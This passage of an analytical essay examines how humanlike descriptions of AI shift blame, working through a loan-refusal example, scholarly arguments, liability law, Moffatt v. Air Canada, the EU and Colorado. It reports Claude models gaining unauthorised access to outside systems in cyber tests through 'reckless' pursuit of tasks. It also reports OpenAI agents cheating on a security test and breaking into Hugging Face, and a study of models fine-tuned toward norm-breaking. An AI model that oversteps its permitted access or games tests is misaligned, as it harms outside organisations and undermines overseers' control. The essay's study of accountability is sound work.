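Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, tries to identify what goes wrong when people think about systems in human terms. One fault is exaggeration. A newspaper article about the chess program AlphaZero described it as playing intuitively and with a romantic style, and as "wiser" than its rival. In another of Placani's examples, health professionals compared answers to 195 patients' questions and rated 45% of ChatGPT's as empathetic, against fewer than 5% of physicians'. Placani objects that empathy includes sharing another person's feelings, which a chatbot cannot do. (The professionals were rating written answers, though, and someone can call a letter kind without holding any view about its author's feelings.)

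In the loan case, an exaggerated explanation can discourage an applicant from asking for a review. An applicant who reads that the system "carefully considered" their file may believe they have already had one.

Placani also argues that anthropomorphism is a fallacy. It can be a factual error, as when someone says that their car is angry with them, or a bad inference, as when someone concludes that a robot is friendly because it waved. Judgments of responsibility can go wrong in the same way. Someone who reads that a system decided to refuse a loan may infer that it has a mind and can act intentionally, and so hold it responsible. Placani holds that intentional action has to come from mental states such as beliefs and desires, which current systems cannot plausibly have. Blaming them is also futile, since they would not understand the blame.

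More seriously, other parties may escape attention. Placani mentions owners, developers and governments, who have separate duties to use, build and regulate systems responsibly. If people think of the system as a free agent, they may also conclude that nobody could have controlled it.

Placani says that anthropomorphism distorts how people reach a judgment, but not necessarily the judgment itself. Suppose our applicant decides that the refusal was unfair because the scoring system is spiteful. The refusal may well have been unfair, perhaps because the applicant missed both payments while in hospital. But spite is the wrong reason, and blaming it doesn't show the applicant that the lender could change the rule.

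This argument works only against people who make the mistake. Placani defines the fallacy as an erroneous or unwarranted attribution, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who uses Dennett's intentional stance to predict a score and believes nothing about the system's mind. Freire and colleagues likewise accept that some psychological descriptions of artificial systems may be justified. Placani answers that language also affects unconscious thinking, so words like "think" and "recognise" might influence even people who reject them on reflection. This relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that quick, automatic processes drive moral judgment. The theory makes such an influence plausible but doesn't establish its size.

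### How giving reasons can attract blame

Unlike Nissenbaum and Placani, Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with explanations. They think that explaining a system's outputs could make the scapegoat problem worse.

1. To blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind their conduct, when those reasons fall short of what others can expect of them.
2. People who ask why an algorithm made a decision expect to hear its reasons.
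3. A post-hoc explanation looks like a statement of those reasons.
4. A system with post-hoc explanations can therefore look like a fitting target of blame.
5. Blame directed at the system obscures the responsibility of the people who developed it.

The account of blame comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats blame as a change in how we see our relationship with someone, in response to attitudes of theirs that have damaged it. A customer might stop trusting a bank manager who turned out to have refused them out of prejudice. Lima and colleagues claim only that people who receive a scoring system's "reasons" may see it as capable of such a relationship.

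They use the Path Model of Blame, from psychology, to connect looking like an agent with receiving blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes that people assign blame by asking a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. People first notice that an event has violated a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, they may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally.

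For an intentional act, people then consider the agent's reasons and blame the agent less if those reasons justify the act. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

Suppose one of our applicant's two recorded missed payments was a bank error. With one missed payment the score would have been 6, so the lender has refused someone it should have approved. The table applies the model first to a clerk who relied on the record, and then to the scoring system as it might seem to someone who has read a fluent explanation.

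| Question | The clerk | The scoring system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent cause the refusal? | Yes | Yes, if the reader counts the system as an agent |
| Was the refusal intentional? | Yes, although the mistake about the payment wasn't | Apparently, because the system seems to have had reasons |
| Did the reasons justify it? | Partly, since the clerk trusted the record | Partly, for the same reason |
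| Should the agent have caught the mistake? | Yes, if checking records is part of the job | It is hard to say what duty a scoring system could have |
| Could the agent have caught it? | Yes, by phoning the applicant | Apparently, because the system seems competent |

Lima and colleagues see two ways for an explanation to increase blame. It can make the decision look intentional, because beliefs and desires are part of what people ordinarily mean by acting intentionally. It can also make the system look capable of making good decisions, and therefore of avoiding bad ones. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trusted the accompanying explanations too much.

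The Path Model supports this argument only in part. On the intentional path, good reasons reduce blame, as Lima and colleagues acknowledge, so an explanation that makes a refusal look well justified could protect the system from blame, and perhaps the lender too. On the unintentional path, blame depends on obligation as well as capacity, and seeming competent doesn't create an obligation. Readers might not ask whether the system has one, or might assume it has the clerk's obligations, but the argument doesn't establish that they do either.

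The argument also has a gap, because the Path Model describes how people judge an agent, and none of its steps requires them to blame one agent less because they blame another more. Malle and colleagues allow the agent to be a group, so an applicant could think badly of the system and still blame the lender. They add that people who blame someone publicly must be able to give grounds, which others can check. An applicant who tells an ombudsman that "the algorithm" is at fault will probably be asked who chose to use it.

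Lima and colleagues suggest only that explanations may add to the blame that people already direct at AI systems. Most of their evidence is indirect, drawn from separate research on blame, robots and overreliance. Lima and colleagues later tested related claims in experiments in 2023, as did Hindennach and colleagues in separate work.

### How an applicant can seem to be in control

Blame might also move to the affected person, as Lima and colleagues argue about counterfactual explanations. They use the idea of "meaningful human control", which its proponents regard as a condition for holding people responsible for what automated systems do. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to some human agent. Its tracing condition requires somebody to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have.

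Post-hoc explanations are supposed to give affected people that understanding. If our applicant has read that they would have been approved with one missed payment instead of two, they may seem to meet the tracing condition. They appear to know how the system works, and they know how to get a different result next time. This makes it easy to conclude that the result was up to them.

Lima and colleagues reply that explanations provide little understanding or control. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution for images, show which regions a model used but not how it used them. An explanation can also be accurate but useless. For example, telling loan applicants that they lack collateral doesn't help them obtain any.

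The argument depends on distinguishing the applicant's record from the lender's rule. The applicant may well be responsible for missing two payments, and a lender may reasonably take that into account. But the applicant had no say in how the lender's rule penalizes missed payments, and the counterfactual leaves that penalty out.

Defenders of counterfactuals can fairly answer that Wachter and colleagues also intended these explanations to help people contest decisions. The applicant whose bank made a recording error needs the information a counterfactual provides. A counterfactual becomes misleading when the lender presents it as the whole explanation.

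The two arguments by Lima and colleagues apply to different kinds of letter, neither of which has to mention the lender. A letter about what the system considered may lead people to blame the system, while one about what the applicant should have done differently may lead them to blame the applicant.

### Agency laundering

The lender may only have worded its explanation badly, but Lima and colleagues also worry about organisations that word their explanations to deflect responsibility. They borrow the term "agency laundering" from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who use it for cases in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by attributing it to an algorithm. Suppose the lender's managers know that the penalty excludes many people who have recently been ill. If a customer complains and the managers reply, perhaps truthfully, that the system assesses everyone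 on the same criteria, they are laundering their agency, because they chose those criteria.

An organisation could use explanations to emphasise the system's part in the decision, or the applicant's. Lima and colleagues compare this to "dark patterns", which are interface designs that trick people into acting against their own interests. They also fear that companies will offer explanations voluntarily to avoid stricter regulation.

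Lima and colleagues mainly have developers in mind, including executives of the companies that build systems. Developers tend to have the money to compensate people, and they profit from the product. If they never have to pay for harm, they may go on building unsafe systems. Lima and colleagues accept that others can share responsibility, and leave the division between developers and users to future work. In the loan case, I would give more attention to the lender. It bought or built the model, used its scores to refuse applicants and wrote the letter, so it has at least as much to gain from wording that leaves it out.

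A court could hold the company liable whatever the public thinks, but Lima and colleagues give two reasons to care about public opinion. It influences how legislators regulate new technologies, and a liability rule that people find alien may discourage them from adopting useful systems. Among other remedies, they propose using interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations where possible.

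Laundering responsibility requires a motive, but the same wording can result from habit. An outsider who reads "the system was unable to approve your application" can't tell whether the lender meant to hide responsibility. The applicant has the same practical problem either way, though a regulator deciding whether to punish the lender would want to know.

### "AI makes a decision" in policy texts

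The wording matters more in a rule that assigns duties. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (May 2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, examines how policymakers write about AI. One of its examples is the phrase "AI makes a decision", which treats producing an output and deciding to use it as one event. Brookings regards the human choices behind both, such as the training data and the threshold, as central to liability.

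It proposes saying that systems detect, classify, score or rank, and reserving "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. For our lender, the system produces a score of 3 and the lender decides to refuse. If no member of staff looks at the file, it is less obvious when the lender decides. The best answer seems to be that it decided in advance, when it adopted the rule to refuse anyone who scored below 5. A law worded as "the AI decides" omits that earlier decision.

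Brookings also argues for precision. A public body that orders a system able to "see an apple" hasn't specified the lighting, reliability or tolerance for error, so it will have trouble showing that the supplier failed to deliver. Similarly, a rule about cases in which "AI verifies identity" could instead name the contractor, the developer of the face-matching algorithm and the threshold for a match, so that the contractor and developer each have something definite to answer for.

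These are sensible drafting rules, but the Brookings commentary doesn't identify a case in which a company escaped liability because a statute used the wrong verb. It notes that many US state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor. A law can define AI as something that "makes" decisions and still place every duty on the deployer. Brookings expects better wording to improve results only "at the margin", which seems right.

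### Anthropic's models and the question of recklessness

A dispute from autumn 2026 concerns Anthropic's description of its own Claude models in human terms. In September the company published an assessment of four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an evaluation partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

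Anthropic attributes the models' conduct to "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and to "recklessness", meaning they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Both are words for human failings, and a critic could easily read them as blaming the models instead of the people who had left the connection open.

Anthropic has a good defence in that the terms describe behaviour it tested. Its researchers reran one model from points within the original incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real had little effect on the model's actions until that evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An open connection can't explain this difference, because the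 models faced the same situation. Anthropic needs some word for what differs, and its definition of "recklessness" is at least specific enough to test.

The company also discusses its own failures, stating that its testing before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe and that the incidents would probably not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, adds that the models were intentionally running without the usual cyber safeguards. The company has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records and employees for an independent investigation. This lets outsiders ask questions, but the company's description of the agreement mentions no power to impose consequences.

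Anthropic's change of wording complicates the case against mental-state language. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have "believed" that their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of the model's own statements. The July account used a mental-state word, but it directed attention to the people who had set up the tests, because if the models had been misled about where they were, the fault lay with whoever misled them. The September account shifted more of the explanation to the models. Both accounts used human terms, and they differed in emphasis because of what the company said the models believed.

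Joanna Bryson, a longstanding critic of treating AI systems as responsible agents, takes a much harsher view of the company. In an October blog post, *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, Bryson (2026) accuses it of trying to train something that will be "theirs but not their responsibility". This resembles Nissenbaum's complaint about software firms that want ownership without liability. Bryson is criticizing the company's view that its models may deserve moral consideration, and the post doesn't discuss the September assessment. Bryson argues that only humans can be responsible in human society, because responsibility depends on expectations that people enforce on one another, and nobody can enforce them on software that can be copied perfectly and deleted freely. Bryson would also hold regulators to account if they failed to control the company.

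Bryson is right that Anthropic has to answer for what its models do, and nothing in the September assessment denies it. The accusation that the company is trying to avoid liability is weaker. Bryson cites its heavy spending and need for investors, which might give it a reason to avoid liability but doesn't show that it is trying to. Moral consideration and responsibility are also separate. As Placani notes, a baby can be wronged but isn't responsible for anything. A company could believe its models deserve some care and still accept full liability for them.

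Admitting that a model is reckless would also be an odd way for its developer to avoid blame, since the developer trained it. Readers who keep this in mind will take "the model was reckless" as a report of a serious defect, but others may see the model as a rogue employee. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and didn't find a single one. That makes the second view more tempting, and makes it more important for the company to say who approved the model for testing and on what evidence.

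### What technical wording can hide

The assessment's statement that the models had internet access "due to a misconfiguration" also conceals responsibility, though it uses no human terms. Somebody configured the environment, and somebody at Anthropic or its partner could have checked it, but "misconfiguration" refers to neither of them, while "biased reasoning" at least implies something that reasons.

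Nissenbaum had already noticed this problem with the word "bug", which makes a programmer's mistake sound like a natural event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn similarly thought that people say "computer error" when they should say "programmer error", and so fail to learn from it. With machine learning, developers can also use statistics as an excuse, again without treating the system as a person. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they always expected some wrong diagnoses. If it does much worse, they can call the problem a bug and avoid asking whether they were negligent.

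The verbs Brookings recommends have the same limitation. "The system scored your application and ranked it below the cut-off" contains no mental-state language, but it leaves out the lender just as "the system decided to refuse you" does. A sentence can name or omit the responsible party whether or not it uses human terms.

| | Leaves out the lender | Names the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental-state language | "The system decided that you were too risky." | "We refused you because our system considered you too risky. We set the limit it applies." |
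| Technical language | "The application scored below the threshold." | "We refused you because you scored 3. We set the threshold at 5." |

Either version in the right-hand column is better than either version on the left for an applicant who wants to know whom to ask. The critics can reply that mental-state language makes the left-hand column more natural, because a sentence in which the system decides already seems to have an agent, whereas "the application scored below the threshold" may prompt a reader to ask who set the threshold. Freire and colleagues make the related point that active verbs such as "says" can suggest an intentional speaker. But "scores" and "ranks" are active verbs too, so a writer who avoided every hint of agency would have very few verbs left.

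Some of the suspect words are also established technical terms. Brookings concedes that in early AI research an "agent" was a system that selected actions to optimise a measure of performance, "learning" meant fitting parameters to data, and "memory" meant stored information. An engineer who reports that a model "learned" to penalise a postcode is making a precise and useful statement, and replacing the verb would make the fault harder to discuss. The risk arises when an applicant or legislator who doesn't know the technical meaning reads the same sentence. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose goals and limits come from people. The phrase keeps the technical sense of agency and reminds readers that somebody is using the tool.

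Blaming a product may even be a way to put pressure on its maker. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that a large company's software is easier to hold accountable than individual people. When people come to harm after using ChatGPT, the public condemns OpenAI and can press it to change the product. People who do similar harm online often stay anonymous and face no consequences. This is a fair point about famous products from famous companies, but a loan applicant is in a weaker position, because "the system" has no well-known name and may come from a supplier the lender has never mentioned.

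## Whether a system can bear responsibility itself, and what the law says

Blaming a product to put pressure on the company behind it works only if the company is eventually held accountable. A third group of writers thinks blaming the system may be partly justified, because a system can bear some form of responsibility. Their case doesn't depend on current systems having minds. They start from what people achieve by holding someone responsible, such as correcting faults and compensating victims, and ask whether holding a machine responsible could achieve some of it too.

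### Responsibility without a mind

Bernd Carsten Stahl, who works on the ethics of computing, proposed in 2006 that computers could be "quasi-responsible". He treats responsibility as something people ascribe for social ends, so he asks whether ascribing it to a computer serves those ends. Philosophers usually ask first whether a computer is a person or an agent, and conclude that it can't be responsible if it is neither. Lima and colleagues list quasi-responsibility among the ways of closing the responsibility gap, since it could fulfil several goals of ordinary moral responsibility.

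Suppose an ombudsman finds that our lender's scoring system wrongly excludes people who have been ill. The ombudsman could suspend the system, much as a professional body suspends a doctor, and reinstate it once it passes a test. That would stop the harm without a long inquiry into who chose which weight. But the ombudsman would have to give the order to the lender, which can switch the system off and would bear the cost of doing so. The sanction works because the organisation behind the system responds to it.

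Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, suggested in 2009 that machines could be "virtually" responsible to the extent that they appear to be morally responsible. People already rely on appearances when they praise or blame one another, since they never inspect each other's minds first. Virtual responsibility would let people judge the behavior of human-like machines without first settling whether a machine could be conscious.

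This is plausible as a description of how people react to machines, but awkward as a rule for deciding who should answer for a decision. Clara, the assistant with the warm voice, would bear more virtual responsibility than a letter with a bare score of 3, even if the same formula produced both refusals. The lender chooses Clara's voice, so it could increase the system's share of responsibility by buying a better one. Coeckelbergh has also proposed starting from the people whom algorithms affect and giving developers and deployers duties to anticipate and prevent harm to them, an approach that gives the lender no such incentive.

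### People in charge of machine agents

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that machines such as self-driving cars exercise a kind of agency, but he regards it as collaborative, with people who "initiate, supervise, and manage" it (quoted by Lima and colleagues). His aim is to direct the search for a responsible party to whoever has the senior role, without denying that the machine acted.

In the loan case, the system produces the score, but the lender is the senior partner because it starts the process, sets the threshold, watches the default rate and can stop using the system. If a software firm hosts the model and adjusts its weights remotely, some of the responsibility moves to that firm. Nyholm's view is compatible with a sentence like "our system considered you too risky", provided the letter also names the organisation in charge.

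*Acting with AI*, a legal paper from June 2026, applies a similar idea to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together, and distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". It leaves tool use to the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings. For collaborative planning, it borrows the test courts apply to independent contractors, which depends on how much control the hiring party kept.

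A loan officer who types figures into a formula is using a tool. An officer who asks an AI agent to plan the review of 500 applications, amends the plan and lets the agent carry it out is closer to collaborating with it. Nyholm's approach gives clear answers in both cases because somebody is supervising, but it helps much less when an agent has drifted away from anything its user asked for.

One response is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Lima and colleagues cite a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a person of high enough standing could do this for military robots, and note that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause. A director of our lender could accept responsibility for the scoring model in the same way. Unless the law requires this, though, the firms most likely to volunteer are those that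 expect few claims.

### Legal personhood and the comparison with corporations

A legislature could go further and make a system a legal person, able to own property, owe duties and appear in court as a defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes fictional legal personhood, which corporations have, from the legal identity of an individual human. A system would need only the fictional kind to pay compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating victims for the damage they cause. A victim would then have one defendant and wouldn't need to prove whether the developer, supplier or deployer was at fault.

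Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They agree that lawmakers could make a system a legal person, because legal personhood is a fiction to which they can attach whatever rights and duties they like. But they object that people could use an electronic person as a shield against their own liability, and that those it harmed would struggle to enforce their rights against it.

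Suppose our lender transfers its scoring system to an electronic person with £5,000 in the bank. A court then finds that the system unlawfully refused 40 applicants and awards them £2,000 each, or £80,000 in total. The electronic person can pay each of them only £125, while the lender keeps its profits and owes nothing.

Lima and colleagues report the objection that punishing a system is meaningless because it can't suffer or be culpable. The lawyer Gabriel Hallevy has nevertheless proposed direct criminal liability for AI systems, as *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) explains. Speeding requires no guilty mind, so on Hallevy's account a court might convict the program driving a self-driving car. It is unclear what sentence the court could impose. The program would need assets to pay a fine, and banning it would amount to a product recall, which a regulator could order without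 a trial.

Defenders of personhood can reply that courts fine corporations even though corporations don't suffer or feel guilt either. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, discusses this comparison in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Because the word "personhood" makes people nervous, Weinstock also likes to think of "incorporation", which gives a nonhuman thing some rights and lets it sue or be sued.

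The comparison with corporations refutes the claim that only beings with feelings can be legal persons. It is a weaker answer to the objection that personhood would shield people from liability, because fining a corporation costs its shareholders money, and they can replace its managers. A legal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) extends this point to two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), Hindu idols and rivers. All have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world themselves, without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in the responsible role. The article concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them.

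A legislature could avoid the £125 problem by requiring every electronic person to carry insurance. The lender and the developer would then pay the premiums, but the legislature could make them pay more directly by holding them liable even when they are not at fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes another route, a fund to compensate victims. Personhood would add most for a system that has no owner, but such a system would have no one to pay its premiums.

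Others would give systems duties without making them legal persons. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) observe that even laws protecting animals work by imposing duties on humans, and propose treating AI agents as legal actors with duties of their own. In practice, such a duty requires the developer to build an agent that obeys the law. If the agent breaks the law anyway, a court still needs a person or company to pay.

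### Examining a model's rationale

A more modest proposal gives the system a part in accountability but no responsibility. Bovens's definition requires an actor that explains its conduct to a forum. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) suggest treating the model as a "proxy actor". The model generates a rationale for what it did, and an auditor or regulator examines the rationale as if it were testimony. The investigation then moves to the people who chose the training data, adjusted the model and configured it for use. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an auditing method and say they are not claiming that the model is a legal person or morally culpable.

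They tested the idea on LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They further trained one version of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and another on rules rewritten to favour breaking those norms. All versions then faced 100 dilemmas. In one type, the model acted as an administrator who discovers that an unqualified candidate won a post through favouritism, and had to choose between silently processing the decision and leaking it to the victim.

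Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 rationales per model without knowing which version had produced them. Of the original LLaMA model's rationales, 40% were based on safety rules and another 40% on moral principles. Self-interest was the basis for 85% of the rationales from the norm-breaking LLaMA model and about 65% of those from the norm-breaking Pixtral model. About 70% of the norm-breaking Qwen model's rationales were still based on moral principles.

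A system prompt, the standing instruction a deployer gives a model, could override the further training. A prompt that stressed honesty and fairness led every LLaMA version to give moral rationales in all cases, and one with the opposite message pushed even the original model to 85% self-interest.

These results support looking beyond the model for the people responsible, but they also show why the rationale alone can't identify them. A self-interested rationale might come from the developer's training data or from the deployer's prompt. An investigator would need records of both, the kind of documentation Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Unlike most auditors, they knew from the start what each version had learned.

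The rationales resembled the training text only in some respects. Selected keywords appeared with similar relative frequency in both, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.90. But the phrases that best distinguished norm-following from norm-breaking text ranked in roughly the opposite order in the outputs and the training data, with correlations of about −0.7. The norm-breaking scenarios were also 2.3 times longer, and a single AI model had written the norm-breaking rules, so some of what carried over from the training text may have been style.

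Comparing a model's rationale to testimony is reasonable if it reminds people that courts check what witnesses tell them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a rationale may not capture what happened inside the model, and warn that an explicit, consistent rationale for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one. If the rationale is that an applicant's missed payments suggest unreliability, someone should ask the lender why missed payments suggest this.

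### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animals cause harm that their owners neither intend nor foresee, and the law has long dealt with this without treating animals as persons. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to apply this approach to AI. Inspired by medieval English law, they classify systems by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly each system is tied to a responsible person or organisation.

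| Category | Danger | Responsible owner | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and has no traceable owner |

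Whatever we call the system, our lender owns it and so answers for it, much as a dog's owner answers for a dog of any breed. This comparison helps answer Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame anyone for a learning machine's unforeseeable output. A dog's owner may have been unable to predict a particular bite, but chose to keep the dog and was in the best position to restrain it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a related proposal based on the UK's Animals Act 1971. Under that act, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. For other species, including dogs, the keeper is generally liable without fault only if they knew about a trait that made the harm likely. Under the proposal, users who know that an agent is dangerous and lose control of it would be responsible for what follows. The paper acknowledges that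 users may have no way of knowing that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random.

The analogy between software and animals is also weak in other ways. A faulty scoring model can reject thousands of applicants in a day, far more people than a dog could bite. Animal law focuses on keepers and offers little guidance on breeders, yet a model's developer determines much of its behavior. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* points out that strict liability assumes somebody created a danger they could control. Under that assumption, there is no obvious defendant when a wild wolf causes harm.

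Weinstock expects "wolves", or ownerless agents, to appear once thousands of agents delegate work to one another and nobody can trace an action back to a person. Farrar cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had an identifiable owner, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves. Weinstock suggests that a banking website could refuse entry to any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity, as a dog's collar does. This seems the most practical part of the proposal, because it would identify a defendant before anything went wrong.

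### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts and legislatures have so far kept responsibility with people and companies. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

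According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The tribunal noted that Air Canada never explained the basis for its argument.

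The tribunal decided the case under the tort of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal found that he had proved all of this. Customers had no reason to trust one part of the website over another, and it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

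The chatbot's conversational manner therefore gave the airline no protection. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. For example, it claimed that its contract terms excluded liability but didn't supply them. The customer also had an easier case than our loan applicant would. A business must take reasonable care not to mislead its customers, but a lender generally has no duty to lend, so the applicant would have to identify some other wrong, such as unlawful discrimination.

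### Why an employer's liability doesn't simply carry over

Air Canada's argument, as the tribunal recorded it, would also have excused the airline for mistakes by its human staff. Common law prevents this through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If a loan officer carelessly gives a customer false information, the lender may have to pay for the resulting loss even if it trained the officer well. The rule doesn't normally cover wrongs committed by independent contractors.

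Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the worker, and current law doesn't recognise wrongs by software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI system can't be a defendant, bear legal fault or pay compensation, though some of the mock jurors in their study blamed the system. The tribunal in *Moffatt* avoided this difficulty by treating the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and finding that the airline itself had been careless.

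That route can leave a customer who deals with a machine worse off than one who deals with a person. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still given a wrong answer, a claim based on the airline's negligence might have failed. The airline would have been liable if an employee had carelessly given the same answer.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) looks for a remedy in agency law, the rules on people who act for others. It suggests that a comparable rule could make the organisations that design, deploy and supervise an AI agent liable for it, though it doesn't argue that agency law applies directly to AI agents. As in agency law, an agent built for a particular field, such as lending, would also have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant. The paper acknowledges that this might discourage well-resourced developers from building specialist agents and leave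 the work to firms that build less safe ones.

The third position has most to offer the law here. A court could treat the system as if it had made an employee's mistake, only to make the company pay for it. The court would be using the form of human responsibility, but the system itself would bear none.

### Product liability in the European Union

Another way to avoid proving carelessness is to treat the system as a defective product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems. The directive also treats a software developer as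 a manufacturer.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. An individual could still find it impossible to prove a defect in an opaque model, so the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the defendant fails to disclose evidence. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) adds that liability extends to software updates, which matters for systems that change after sale.

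Our applicant would gain almost nothing from these rules, which compensate individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A refused loan is a purely financial loss, and under the directive's preamble neither pure economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. A patient injured by a faulty insulin recommendation has a much better claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to persons but not for lost money. The article gives JPMorgan as an example of a bank that leaves customers to bear an agent's losses.

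The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers remained divided in late October over bringing such rules back. For now, an applicant in the EU has to rely on other law, including national rules against discrimination.

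### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in which automated technology materially influences access to loans, jobs, housing and certain other services. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

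Suppose a court awards our applicant $10,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault for biased training data and the lender 40% at fault for ignoring warning signs. The developer owes $6,000 and the lender $4,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may receive only the lender's $4,000, because the act makes each company liable for the whole sum only if existing law already does.

A developer is liable under this section only if the lender used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. If the lender bought a tool for sorting customer emails and used it to score loan applications, the developer would owe nothing under the section. The act voids contract clauses that pass on a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct, with an exception for developers whose product the lender misused. Both companies may still buy insurance.

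Under a further provision, using automated technology in a decision is no defence to any obligation or liability under state or federal law, which bars the excuse that the tribunal rejected in *Moffatt*.

Under the act, technology generates "output", such as a score, and the deployer makes the decision. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), is worded less precisely and refers to the technology itself making a consequential decision. Brookings criticises this phrasing, though the act's duties still fall on developers and deployers.

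The fault rule covers only discrimination claims under existing law and gives nobody a new right to sue. If the lender refused an applicant because of a harsh but non-discriminatory penalty, the applicant can't use the rule. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act's other duties, such as telling people what part the technology played.

Some details are still unsettled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline in *A view from DC*. The attorney general's implementing rules were in draft in October and included a promise to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of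 the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

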